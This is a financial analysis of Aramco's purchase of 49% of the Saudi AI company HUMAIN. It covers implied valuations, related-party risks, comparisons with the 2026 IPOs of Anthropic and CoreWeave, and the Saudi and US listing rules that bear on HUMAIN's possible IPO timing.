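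The assets are harder to assess, because neither owner has publicly named them. In October 2025, Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* suggested two likely ones, the subsidiary Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 of Groq's AI chips. In February 2025, Aramco had announced another $1.5 billion to expand that data centre. But HUMAIN was already promoting what is probably the same site in August 2025, so a formal transfer might add little to the computing power it was already selling.

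Transferring Aramco Digital to HUMAIN would be a bigger change. Aramco launched the unit in early 2023 to sell technology to other businesses, and planned to invest $1.9 billion over three years, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. HUMAIN would gain experienced staff and perhaps some customers, but would also have to combine another set of accounts with its own before an IPO.

Aramco also owns shares in AI start-ups through its venture capital funds. Al-Eqtisadiah lists investments in Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models. There is no sign that Aramco has transferred these shares to HUMAIN. The Zhipu stake would be awkward for HUMAIN to hold because it needs American export licences.

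The most distinctive asset would be Aramco's own industrial software. By late 2025, Aramco had found 442 uses for AI in its operations and had deployed more than 200 systems, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. One of them controls gas processing at the Fadhili plant. In a trial from October 2024 to April 2025, it cut the plant's use of steam and purifying chemicals by 10% to 15% and its energy use by about 5%. Aramco then adopted it permanently. HUMAIN could try to sell such a system to other gas producers, but only if Aramco has given it the software rights.

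### What the price implies about HUMAIN's value

If Aramco had received its new shares for the cash alone, dividing the 9.9 billion riyals by its 49% stake would value HUMAIN at 20.2 billion riyals, or about $5.4 billion, including the cash itself.

This is almost certainly too low, because it treats Aramco's assets as worthless. Each dollar of assets Aramco contributes adds about two dollars to the implied value, since Aramco still receives only 49% of the company. The middle row of the table assumes that Aramco spent all of the $1.9 billion it had planned for Aramco Digital and contributed the business at cost. The figure in the last row is invented.

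| Value of Aramco's contribution besides the 2026 cash | Total contribution | Implied value of HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $1.9 billion | $4.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| $5 billion | $7.6 billion | $15.6 billion |

HUMAIN's investment in xAI is another reason to doubt the lowest figure, $5.4 billion. At that valuation, HUMAIN would have been worth about $2.7 billion without Aramco's cash, less than the $3 billion it had put into xAI alone in February 2026. The figure would make sense only if HUMAIN had borrowed much of that money, the SpaceX shares it received in exchange had lost value, or PIF had kept the investment out of the deal.

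Any cash that Aramco pays after 2026 would also raise the implied value. PIF and Aramco gave a figure only for 2026 and did not say whether more would follow. Aramco's group and PIF have previously spread payments over several years. In 2024 SABIC, a chemicals company that Aramco controls, sold the steelmaker Hadeed to PIF. SABIC received 3.2 billion riyals ($850 million) of the price in the first half of 2025 and was still owed 1.9 billion riyals, according to Aramco's *Second quarter and half year interim report 2025* (2025).

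Neither owner appears to have published a valuation of HUMAIN. Xinhua reported that Aramco again mentioned the assets and the $2.6 billion when it announced its third-quarter results on 3 November 2026. The deal closed a month after that quarter ended, so the first full-year accounts to include the stake will be those for 2026, which Aramco would normally publish in March 2027. They may show how much Aramco valued its whole contribution at, unless it groups HUMAIN with its smaller investments.

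Even an exact figure would be weak evidence of what HUMAIN's shares might fetch in an IPO. A price is usually informative because the buyer loses by paying too much and the seller by accepting too little. The Saudi state was on both sides of this deal. If Aramco overpaid, the state would lose as Aramco's main owner but gain through PIF. Aramco and PIF have also shared a leader since 2019, when PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, became Aramco's chairman.

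The price may still have been right. Aramco has private shareholders, and its board has a duty to them as well as to the state. PIF and Aramco may also have asked independent experts to value the assets. But a fund manager deciding what to pay for HUMAIN's shares would learn more from a much smaller investment by a buyer with no ties to the Saudi government.

### Is Aramco an outside investor?

In September 2026 Hancock wrote that HUMAIN was turning to outside investment and that attracting global investors would be crucial. Aramco's investment comes from outside PIF, but the Saudi state controls both.

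The deal helped PIF, which was short of cash, because it gave HUMAIN $2.6 billion that PIF did not have to provide. In return, PIF gave up almost half of a company that had not yet published any accounts.

For the state as a whole, however, most of the money has only moved between public bodies. Aramco paid $42.3 billion in base dividends in the first half of 2025, mostly to the government and PIF, and it can't pay out money it has invested in HUMAIN. After a share sale in 2024, the government and PIF together held more than 97% of Aramco. If that has not changed much, private shareholders bore less than $80 million of the $2.6 billion.

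Yazeed Al-Humied, a deputy governor of PIF, said the deal would help with "further expanding private sector participation across our portfolio". The purchase itself added private ownership only through the small share of Aramco that private shareholders hold. It could lead to more if a better-funded HUMAIN finds private investors more easily.

A year earlier, Amin had hinted that a chip supplier might invest in HUMAIN, EnterpriseAM reported. An investment by NVIDIA or AMD would have shown that a company with close knowledge of the AI market was willing to risk its own money, although this might have been imperfect evidence because a supplier can recover some of its investment through chip sales. HUMAIN does not appear to have announced such an investment by early December 2026. The loans it signed a week after the Aramco deal also came from a state body, Infra.

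### What HUMAIN gains before an IPO

Besides the cash, HUMAIN gains a potentially large customer. Aramco says it will use HUMAIN's computing infrastructure to develop industrial applications, and its subsidiaries may use it too. But the owners did not announce a contract, a price or a minimum purchase.

Aramco's own figures give a rough idea of how much it might spend. Technology brought it about $5.3 billion of value in 2025, and AI accounted for nearly half, according to Arab News' *Aramco’s AI drives half of its $5.3bn in technology value* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah puts the AI part at 9.8 billion riyals ($2.6 billion), up 45% from 2024. Aramco counts lower running costs and avoided construction spending as well as extra revenue, so this value is not profit. An outside party checks the method.

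Aramco would have no reason to pay more for AI than it gains from it, so $2.6 billion a year is a generous upper limit on what it would spend on the systems it uses today. It developed many of them itself and probably runs some on its own computers. If it spent a tenth of the $2.6 billion with HUMAIN, or $260 million a year, it could rent about 6,200 chips at the price implied by the Together AI deal. That would make Aramco an important customer for HUMAIN's cloud, but too small to fill gigawatts of data centres.

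Al-Eqtisadiah argues that Aramco's experience could help HUMAIN with one of the industry's hardest problems, moving from building data centres and models to selling profitable services. The argument has some merit, because Aramco has tested its software in working plants. But selling software is different from using it to cut your own costs. A rival oil company might hesitate to buy a system that would give Aramco's affiliate access to its production data.

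Aramco publishes its accounts, which could give outsiders their first look at HUMAIN's finances. With a 49% stake, Aramco would normally report its share of HUMAIN's profit or loss. If that share were a loss of $98 million, for example, a reader could divide it by 0.49 to get HUMAIN's total loss of $200 million.

The Hadeed sale shows that Aramco discloses individual payments of less than $1 billion between its group and PIF, but it might not report HUMAIN's results separately. A $98 million loss would be about 0.3% of Aramco's reported adjusted net income of $31.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, small enough to include in a total for all such investments.

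### Two owners to satisfy

Until November 2026, PIF could decide on its own whether to list HUMAIN. It still has the majority, but companies usually need more than 51% of the votes for their biggest decisions, such as issuing new shares, so Aramco can probably block an IPO it opposes. Al-Eqtisadiah's *Aramco completes its acquisition of 49% of HUMAIN with 9.9 billion riyals* (2026) reports that PIF and Aramco will oversee HUMAIN's growth plans together. The two shareholders do not appear to have published their agreement, which would show what each can veto.

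PIF is under pressure to turn its investments into cash, so it may favour an early sale of some of its HUMAIN shares. Aramco has plenty of cash and wants to use HUMAIN's services, so it may be happy to wait. The two would have to agree on the date, the price and whose shares to sell, particularly as a large issue of new shares could take PIF below 50%. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and HUMAIN, and the state also controls Aramco, so the government could settle a serious disagreement.

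Aramco's arrival also means Amin's IPO team has to explain how the contributed businesses fit with the rest of HUMAIN. Investors will want to see how those businesses performed before the transfer. If the businesses shared offices, staff or computers with the rest of Aramco, accountants will have to estimate what they would have cost to run on their own.

### Dealings between related companies

A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and someone with influence over it, such as a large shareholder or another company with the same owner. Such deals are common and often sensible. Aramco, for example, needs computing, and HUMAIN sells it. But the two sides may not bargain as unrelated parties would.

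If Aramco paid HUMAIN $200 million a year for computing with a market price of $160 million, the extra $40 million would add to HUMAIN's pre-tax profit. Investors who valued HUMAIN at 15 times its earnings would then overvalue the company by $600 million. Aramco would recover part of the extra $40 million through its 49% stake, so the arrangement would cost it only about $20 million a year, while its shares would rise in value by $294 million. It could then sell some of those shares in the IPO and start paying the market price.

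These figures are invented, and there is no evidence that Aramco is overpaying. The example shows why an investor would want to see the contract and compare its price with what an unconnected customer such as Cohere pays. After a listing, Aramco could instead use its influence to obtain computing below the market price, and HUMAIN's other shareholders would bear part of the cost.

Aramco also benefits from a high valuation of the assets it contributes, because it can then ask for more shares or pay less cash. Amin knows some of the likely assets well, as he ran Aramco Digital when it agreed to build the Groq data centre. That should help HUMAIN use them, but it is also a reason to have someone else value his earlier projects.

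Aramco may also have a conflict of interest involving Together AI. Prosperity7, one of Aramco's venture funds, helped lead a $305 million funding round for Together AI in February 2025, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. Together AI and HUMAIN plan to share the revenue from a 250 MW data centre, so if Prosperity7 still holds its shares, Aramco gains from both sides of that contract. Aramco's stake in HUMAIN is probably much larger than its stake in Together AI, which gives it more reason to favour HUMAIN, but a prospectus would need to explain both interests.

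## The share markets in Riyadh and New York in 2026

In 2026, investors in New York bought shares in the two largest IPOs on record, while several Saudi companies gave up trying to sell shares. HUMAIN hopes to list in both cities, so it would face two very different groups of buyers if these conditions continued.

### Cancelled offerings in Riyadh

Mutlaq Al Ghowairi Contracting came close to selling shares to the public. MEED's *Contractor puts Tadawul IPO on hold* (2026) reported that it set a price range of 11 to 12.50 riyals a share. At the top of that range, the 30% stake on offer would have raised $800 million and valued the company at about $2.7 billion. Zawya's *Mutlaq Al-Ghowairi Contracting scraps IPO after book-building phase* reported that the company cancelled the offering only after the banks had collected investors' orders. The most likely reason is that the orders were too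 few or too low. The company said it would reconsider a listing later.

The developer Arabian Dyar, which had hoped for a valuation of 16 billion riyals ($4.3 billion), shelved its listing plans for now amid weak market sentiment, according to Zawya's *Arabian Dyar shelves Tadawul IPO plans for now amid weak market sentiment*. Sentiment was also weak outside Saudi Arabia. Zawya's *IPO momentum in GCC hinges on post-summer market conditions* lists Dubai Investment Parks among the companies that delayed offerings until after the summer.

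Lower government spending, which Martin blamed along with the war, hurts contractors and developers directly because the state pays for so much of the country's construction. Their failed share sales are therefore weaker evidence of how an AI company's offering would do, although HUMAIN also depends on state money.

In June, three Saudi industrial companies were still preparing offerings, some of them for the end of the year, according to Arab News' *Three industrial companies planning to list on the Saudi stock market* (2026).

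Some recent offerings had disappointed buyers. The budget airline flynas sold shares at 80 riyals in June 2025, in one of the year's largest Saudi IPOs, and the price fell on the first day of trading. The main Saudi share index fell by more than a tenth in 2025. After a year like that, investors tend to want a discount on shares in a company with no trading history.

Mazen Al-Sudairi, the new head of the Capital Market Authority, is overhauling its rules. Martin (2026) warned in *Saudi market reforms could stall IPO recovery* that the proposed listing rules could lower valuations and discourage banks from backing offerings. That would hurt a company selling shares in 2027, but HUMAIN has more time. Cheaper offerings could even help it, because investors who make money on one IPO are more willing to buy the next.

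#### Foreign buyers

Saudi Arabia opened its share market to foreign investors in 2015, but at first only large institutions with official approval could buy shares directly. The regulator dropped that requirement in February 2026. Foreigners together could still own no more than 49% of a listed company, a limit that would hardly matter to HUMAIN if PIF and Aramco kept most of its shares.

The change makes a New York listing a little less necessary, since American funds could now buy HUMAIN's shares in Riyadh. But some funds hold only shares that trade in the United States, and New York has far more analysts who follow AI companies. Aramco also considered listing on a foreign exchange before its 2019 IPO, but listed only in Riyadh.

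#### How much Riyadh could buy

Aramco's investment implied that HUMAIN was worth between $5.4 billion and $15.6 billion, depending on the value of the contributed assets. A 20% stake would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.1 billion. Even the lower figure is more than Al Ghowairi was trying to raise.

Riyadh's share market has handled much larger sales. Aramco raised $25.6 billion in 2019, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), mostly from Saudi buyers. But Aramco was one of the most profitable companies in the world, and the government badly wanted the sale to succeed. The government might give HUMAIN similar support, and strong orders from Saudi institutions would then be weak evidence of what independent investors thought of the company.

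### Earlier listings of PIF companies

PIF has taken several of its companies public, and the three in the table share some features with HUMAIN. ACWA Power builds power and desalination plants, Saudi Tadawul Group runs the stock exchange, and Elm supplies digital services, mostly to government bodies.

| Company | Trading began | Offer price | Amount raised | Share price at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
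| ACWA Power | October 2021 | 56 riyals | $1.2 billion | About 400 riyals |
| Saudi Tadawul Group | December 2021 | 105 riyals | $1.0 billion | About 215 riyals |
| Elm | February 2022 | 128 riyals | $820 million | About 1,100 riyals |

Someone who bought at the offer price and held until the end of 2024 would have doubled their money in Tadawul Group and made seven or eight times as much in the other two. All three shares fell in 2025.

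The record should help HUMAIN, because Saudi investors remember which sellers made them money. But all three companies were profitable when they listed, and the market was much stronger then than in 2026.

Of the three companies, ACWA Power is the most like HUMAIN's data centre business. It borrows heavily to build plants and repays the debt from long contracts, many of them with state buyers. HUMAIN wants to do the same with leases. ACWA Power sold new shares in its IPO, while PIF sold existing shares in the other two.

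In 2025 ACWA Power raised about 7.1 billion riyals ($1.9 billion) by offering new shares to its existing shareholders, more than it had raised in its IPO. HUMAIN will probably also ask its shareholders for more money if it is still building when it lists.

### Anthropic's $81 billion offering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, in which HUMAIN owns shares, had set the previous record in June by raising $75 billion.

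Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, ABC News reported. The next day they traded around $86, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*. On 24 November they fell to $76, 34% below their earlier peak of $115, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). By 4 December they had recovered to roughly $120, about 45% above the $83 offer price, Fortune reported.

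The small proportion of shares on sale may be part of the explanation. At $97.17 a share, Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, of which it sold only a little over 5%. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors. If HUMAIN sold a similarly small stake, its share price could swing just as widely without any news about the business.

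One analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that investors were only now finding out what the shares were worth (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). But the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive. The recovery by early December suggests that it was too hasty to judge AI shares by the fall.

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, said that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but SpaceX, Anthropic and the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix did raise about $183 billion together between June and November. SK Hynix, which already traded in Seoul, raised $26.5 billion of that through a Nasdaq listing in July, so American investors will buy shares in an AI supplier whose home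 market is abroad. Unlike HUMAIN, however, it had decades of accounts and some of the world's most sought-after memory chips.

The $1.1 billion to $3.1 billion for a fifth of HUMAIN is small compared with these sums, so investors in New York would have enough money for the offering. By late 2028, though, they will probably also be able to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, so a new listing may no longer benefit from a scarcity of AI shares.

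Anthropic listed on a day when worries about AI pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows, Stan reported. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described the listing as a hoped-for boost to the industry after a turbulent stretch.

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge. Investors bought the shares anyway because its sales were growing so fast, with revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of the year compared with $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025. A loss would therefore not rule out a New York listing for HUMAIN, but HUMAIN has yet to publish its revenue and so has not shown that it is growing.

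### CoreWeave: strong sales and expensive debt

CoreWeave, an American company that listed on Nasdaq in March 2025, buys AI chips, installs them in data centres and rents them out. HUMAIN's cloud does the same on a much smaller scale.

CoreWeave's customers want more than it can currently supply. Its revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168% from a year earlier, according to Dina (2026) in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Its backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned, grew from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September. The September backlog equals about nine years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

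CoreWeave still lost $709 million in the quarter, compared with $110 million a year earlier. It earned $207 million from its operations but paid $846 million in interest, more than twice as much as a year before. At the end of September it owed about $46.9 billion.

The debt pays for chips and data centres that CoreWeave needs before it can collect most of the backlog. It expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its forecast revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that a year earlier CoreWeave had cut its 2025 capital spending forecast to between $12 billion and $14 billion, and trimmed its revenue forecast, because an outside developer was late with a data centre. The customer agreed to wait, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. HUMAIN's delayed sites in Riyadh and Dammam carry the same risk, and its tenants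 might be less willing to wait.

CoreWeave's lenders have become wary. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some of the company's bonds recently yielded more than 16%. Its finance chief said that at such rates the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt, which gives the lender no claim on particular assets, through 2027. Instead, CoreWeave planned a loan backed by customer contracts, at an interest rate of perhaps 7% to 7.5%. It also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months.

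The table shows how CoreWeave's share price has changed. The 2026 figures come from Bannon (2026), *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Stock Price Down 4.8%*, and two German market reports, *CoreWeave-Aktie nach -24%* (2026) and *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026).

| Date | CoreWeave share price |
|---|---|
| IPO, March 2025 | $40 |
| 23 June 2026 | $106 |
| 13 November 2026 | $53 |
| About 20 November 2026 | About $40 |
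| 4 December 2026 | About $48 |

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October alone, as investors worried about an AI bubble, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). Good third-quarter results on 10 November lifted them for a few days at most. On 4 December they fell another 12%, while the Nasdaq index lost 2.4%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes*.

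A low share price also makes it harder to raise money. CoreWeave has set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling all of them would have raised $3.7 billion at June's price of $106, but would raise $1.7 billion at $48.

### Which company HUMAIN resembles

Investors value Anthropic far more highly than CoreWeave relative to revenue. At about $120 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $2.2 trillion in early December. Fortune reported that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so it was valued at about 32 times annualized revenue. CoreWeave's loss per share implies that it has about 560 million shares, worth $27 billion at $48 each, or less than twice its annualized revenue. With debt included, the whole business is valued at about five times revenue.

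HUMAIN would prefer to be valued like Anthropic, and its models and HUMAIN One give it some claim to be a software company. But Anthropic mainly rents the kind of computing that HUMAIN wants to sell. Data centres will take most of HUMAIN's spending and will probably bring in most of its income, so CoreWeave is the closer comparison.

HUMAIN's debts could also resemble CoreWeave's, since it and its partners might borrow roughly $49 billion for 3 GW, slightly more than CoreWeave owes now. The interest would be about $3.6 billion a year at 7.25% and $7.4 billion at 15%. CoreWeave's experience suggests that signed contracts with reliable customers can account for most of the difference between those rates, and that fast-growing sales won't protect the share price if investors doubt that a company can afford its debt.

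HUMAIN's leases to hyperscalers are less comparable to CoreWeave's business. A tenant that brings its own chips bears the risk that they will lose value, while HUMAIN collects rent on a building that should last for decades. If most of its income came from such leases, investors might compare it with an ordinary data centre landlord, which grows more slowly than CoreWeave but has steadier profits.

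#### State owners

HUMAIN is less likely than CoreWeave to run out of money halfway through construction. CoreWeave has to persuade private lenders to keep financing it, while HUMAIN can also turn to PIF, Aramco and state lenders such as Infra. Private banks may charge HUMAIN lower interest if they expect the Saudi state to support it in a crisis.

That protection is worth more to lenders than to small shareholders. If PIF rescued HUMAIN by buying new shares at a low price, the lenders would get their money back but the other shareholders would own much less of the company. State control also creates a risk that HUMAIN will build faster than its customers need, which Amin said he would do if the crown prince asked him. CoreWeave's managers can also build too fast, but its lenders can stop them sooner by refusing to finance more construction.

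HUMAIN also needs American export licences for its best chips and has data centres within range of Iranian missiles, two risks that CoreWeave largely avoids. Investors would probably want a lower price to accept them. But Amin says that HUMAIN's data centres are about 30% cheaper for customers. If its own costs are that much lower, it could make a profit at prices where CoreWeave would lose money.

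#### State customers

CoreWeave sells mainly to technology companies, whereas HUMAIN also sells to Saudi ministries and expects to sell to Aramco. ACWA Power and Elm show that investors in Riyadh will pay well for income from state customers, who rarely go bankrupt and often sign long contracts.

Investors in New York may be more sceptical of HUMAIN's state contracts, since a ministry might choose the company because the crown prince chairs it. State customers and PIF also both depend heavily on oil, so the customers may cut their budgets at the same time as PIF cuts its funding. HUMAIN could reassure these investors by publishing its backlog, as CoreWeave does, and listing contracts from state bodies separately.

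## 2027 to 2029: the steps and rules between preparation and a listing

HUMAIN could apply to list in New York with two years of accounts or fewer, but Riyadh's main market normally requires three. Amin hopes to list the company in both cities, so the timing will depend largely on the Saudi rules.

### What Riyadh requires

A company that wants to sell shares to the Saudi public applies to the Capital Market Authority for permission to offer them and, at the same time, to the Saudi Exchange to list them. The authority's *Rules on the Offer of Securities and Continuing Obligations* (2017), last amended in January 2026, set the conditions for an offer. The applicant must be a joint stock company that has carried on the same main activity for at least three years and has audited accounts for at least the previous three financial years. It also needs experienced managers and enough working capital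 for the 12 months after it publishes its prospectus.

The Saudi Exchange has a Main Market and a smaller market, Nomu, with lighter requirements. The table draws on the exchange's *Become an Issuer* and on *Principal listing and maintenance requirements and procedures*, a February 2026 summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

| | Main Market | Nomu |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum value of the company | 300 million riyals ($80 million) | 50 million riyals ($13 million) |
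| Free float | At least 30% | At least 20%, or shares worth 50 million riyals if they make up at least 10% |
| Outside shareholders | At least 200 | At least 50 |
| Operating record | Three years | One year |
| Buyers | Institutions and individuals | Qualified investors, such as funds |
| Time before the original owners can sell their remaining shares | Usually six months | 12 months |

HUMAIN would easily meet the Main Market's minimum value. Even the lowest valuation implied by the Aramco deal, 20.2 billion riyals, is 67 times that minimum.

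Neither the offer rules nor the exchange's list of Main Market requirements includes a minimum profit. Martin's warning that young companies generally have to show a record of profit may therefore describe the regulator's usual practice rather than a written rule. The exchange advertises that Nomu requires no such record, which suggests that Main Market applicants expect questions about profit. Baker McKenzie says the regulator can reject a company that meets every condition if it thinks a listing would be bad for investors.

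The working capital condition could be harder to meet for a company that is still building. If HUMAIN adds about 420 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, the buildings alone will cost roughly $4.2 billion a year. The company would probably have to show that its cash and signed loans cover the payments due in the year after the prospectus.

A 30% float would be worth between $1.6 billion and $4.7 billion at the valuations implied by the Aramco deal. But the regulator can accept a smaller float, as it has for companies with the same owners. Aramco sold only 1.5% of its shares in 2019, and ACWA Power sold about 11% in 2021.

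#### Nomu and listing without an IPO

HUMAIN could apply to list on Nomu in 2027, once it has audited accounts for 2026. But it would reach far fewer buyers there, and a foreign investor living outside Saudi Arabia could not own 10% or more of the company.

Moving up to the Main Market later may also become harder. Draft rules that the regulator opened to a 30-day consultation in November 2026 would require Nomu companies to meet financial performance criteria to move up (Diaaeddine, 2026, *How Saudi Arabia's proposed Nomu reforms could reshape its parallel market*). A company whose accumulated losses passed 20% of its capital would have to publish a plan to correct them within 60 days. HUMAIN could well have losses on that scale while its data centres are new, so Nomu would be a poor route to the Main Market.

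Another draft would let subsidiaries of Main Market companies list there without an IPO, according to the Capital Market Authority's *The CMA Calls for Public Consultation on the Mechanism for Listing Subsidiaries* (2026). HUMAIN would probably not qualify, because a subsidiary is normally a company that its parent controls, and Aramco, which is on the Main Market, owns only 49% of HUMAIN. This route would also raise no money for HUMAIN, because the company would list its shares without selling new ones. Consultation on the proposal closed in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the regulator has adopted it.

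### When HUMAIN could apply

HUMAIN's first full calendar year is 2026, so its third will end on 31 December 2028. Listed Saudi companies have three months to publish their annual accounts. If HUMAIN takes three months to prepare its 2028 accounts, it could apply to list at the end of March 2029.

The date is earlier if the regulator counts 2025 as a financial year, which would make the 2027 accounts HUMAIN's third set. HUMAIN operated for less than eight months in 2025, but the offer rules refer to "financial years", and a new company's first financial year is often shorter than 12 months. HUMAIN would still have to wait until 12 May 2028, three years after its launch, to meet the condition on its main activity.

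The regulator can also waive any of these conditions if it is satisfied that the offer is in investors' interests and that investors have the information they need. The table assumes that HUMAIN's accounts are ready three months after the end of the year and that trading begins six months after the application. The six-month figure is a guess, and a company as complicated as HUMAIN could take longer.

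| Accounts the regulator accepts | Earliest application | Start of trading |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, 2027 and 2028 | End of March 2029 | End of September 2029 |
| Part of 2025, then 2026 and 2027 | 12 May 2028 | Mid-November 2028 |
| 2026 and 2027, with a waiver | End of March 2028 | End of September 2028 |
| 2026 only, with a waiver | End of March 2027 | End of September 2027 |

Amin's window runs from late October 2028 to late October 2029, so HUMAIN could list within it without a waiver. It would have only about a month to spare if the regulator insists on three full years, but almost a year if the regulator counts 2025.

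If the regulator counts 2025, a waiver to apply with two full years of accounts would bring the listing forward by only about six weeks. It would help more if the regulator does not count 2025, or if HUMAIN wants to list before Amin's window opens.

If the regulator approves the offer more than six months after the end of the last audited year, HUMAIN must also supply more recent accounts that an auditor has reviewed. If the last audited year is 2028, this would apply to any approval after June 2029.

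#### What could delay the application

A company that has gone through a "material restructuring" must wait one financial year before it applies to list. Such restructurings include buying assets worth more than 30% of the company's net assets, or buying another company whose equity is at least 30% of its own. The assets Aramco contributed could be large enough to count. Because the deal closed around the start of November 2026, the wait would end by December 2027 at the latest. It would affect only the earliest date in the table, unless HUMAIN receives some of the assets later.

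Another large purchase could cause a longer delay. If HUMAIN had net assets of $5 billion and bought a data centre company with $2 billion of equity in June 2028, it could not apply to list until June 2029 and might not begin trading until December, after Amin's window ends.

Baker McKenzie says the same wait applies after a company changes its capital using outside financing. The offer rules do not include this in their conditions for a share offer, so it may come from another regulation or an older version. If it still applies, Amin should avoid selling a stake to a chip supplier shortly before the IPO.

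The regulator also has to decide what HUMAIN's main activity is and whether it has stayed the same for three years. HUMAIN started with models and a few megawatts of computing capacity, and by 2028 it may earn most of its money from renting out data centres. The company can argue that all of this is AI infrastructure and services, but a strict official might date the main business from the opening of the first large sites in 2027.

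According to the exchange's summary, a company must also have had "substantially the same management" for the three years. The offer rules contain no such wording, but a change of chief executive before the listing could still raise questions.

### Selling the shares in Riyadh

HUMAIN must appoint financial and legal advisers before it applies. It then submits a draft prospectus in Arabic, three years of accounts, reports on its finances and legal position, and letters in which banks commit to underwrite the offer, which means buying any shares that investors don't.

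Once the regulator approves an offer, the company usually has six months to complete it. Arabian Dyar, which shelved its IPO, had received approval on 31 December 2025 to sell 30% of its shares, according to Argaam's *CMA approves Aldyar Alarabiya 30% IPO on TASI* (2025). That approval would have lapsed at the end of June 2026. Once approved, HUMAIN could therefore wait a few months for better market conditions, but it would need a new approval if the six months ran out.

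In November 2026 the regulator made underwriting riskier for banks. They must now sign underwriting agreements before they collect investors' orders and buy all the shares on offer even if demand is weak, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia tightens IPO rules, requires underwriters to purchase all offered shares* (2026). If HUMAIN were worth $9.3 billion, the middle estimate from the Aramco deal, a 30% offering would be worth $2.8 billion. The banks would probably spread that risk among many firms and might insist on a lower price.

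The new rules also limit investors' orders to the cash and cash equivalents they have. Investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to order more than they want, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Under the new rules, a fund with $100 million in cash can't order $500 million of shares, so HUMAIN's order book should be better evidence of real demand.

### What happens to PIF's majority

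PIF owns 51% of HUMAIN, so HUMAIN can sell very few new shares to other investors before PIF loses its majority. If HUMAIN had 90 shares and issued another 10, PIF's 45.9 shares would fall from 51% of the company to 45.9%, and Aramco's 44.1 shares would fall from 49% to 44.1%, although neither had sold anything.

PIF's stake would fall from 51% to 50% if new shares made up 1.96% of the enlarged company. If Aramco sold existing shares instead, PIF would keep 51%, but HUMAIN would receive no money.

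| Offering | PIF | Aramco | New investors | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 0% | Nobody |
| New shares, 10% of the enlarged company | 45.9% | 44.1% | 10% | HUMAIN |
| Aramco sells 10% of the company | 51% | 39% | 10% | Aramco |
| New shares, 30% of the enlarged company | 35.7% | 34.3% | 30% | HUMAIN |
| Aramco sells 30% of the company | 51% | 19% | 30% | Aramco |

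If HUMAIN were valued at $9.3 billion before the offering, it would raise about $1 billion by selling new shares making up 10% of the company, or 6% of the $16 billion of equity that 3 GW might need. New shares making up 30% would raise about $4 billion, or a quarter of the equity needed.

PIF has accepted this kind of dilution before. When ACWA Power sold new shares in 2021, PIF's stake fell from 50% to about 44%. The Saudi state would remain in control of HUMAIN, because PIF and Aramco would own 70% between them even after the largest offering in the table. But PIF's own stake would fall to 45.9%, so it would lose an ordinary shareholder vote if Aramco and all the new investors voted against it.

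PIF could keep its majority by buying some of the new shares. In the 10% example, it would have to buy a little over 41% of them to stay above half. That would cost it roughly $420 million, even though one purpose of the IPO is to reduce HUMAIN's need for PIF's money.

A mixture of new and existing shares may suit both owners better. HUMAIN could sell new shares to pay for construction while Aramco or PIF sold some of theirs. Baker McKenzie reports that the regulator usually bars founding shareholders from selling their remaining shares for six months after trading begins. The regulator has sometimes extended the ban to as long as five years, as it did with telecommunications companies.

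### What New York requires

A foreign company registers its shares with the SEC on Form F-1, which contains the prospectus. HUMAIN could first submit a draft confidentially. SEC staff usually send their first questions within about a month, and the company answers them and revises the draft, often several times. It has to publish the documents at least 15 days before its formal presentations to investors begin. HUMAIN could therefore be months into an American application before the public learned of it.

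The SEC normally asks for three years of audited accounts. It accepts two from a company with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue, and a younger company can provide accounts from the date it began. Nasdaq lets a loss-making company join its top tier if it is worth at least $850 million and had revenue of at least $90 million in its last financial year. At the price implied by the Together AI deal, HUMAIN could bring in $90 million a year by renting out about 2,200 chips.

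HUMAIN could use international accounting standards without converting its figures to American standards. Saudi companies use a version of the international standards with additions from SOCPA, the Saudi accountants' organisation, so HUMAIN's accounts would also have to state that they comply with the original international version.

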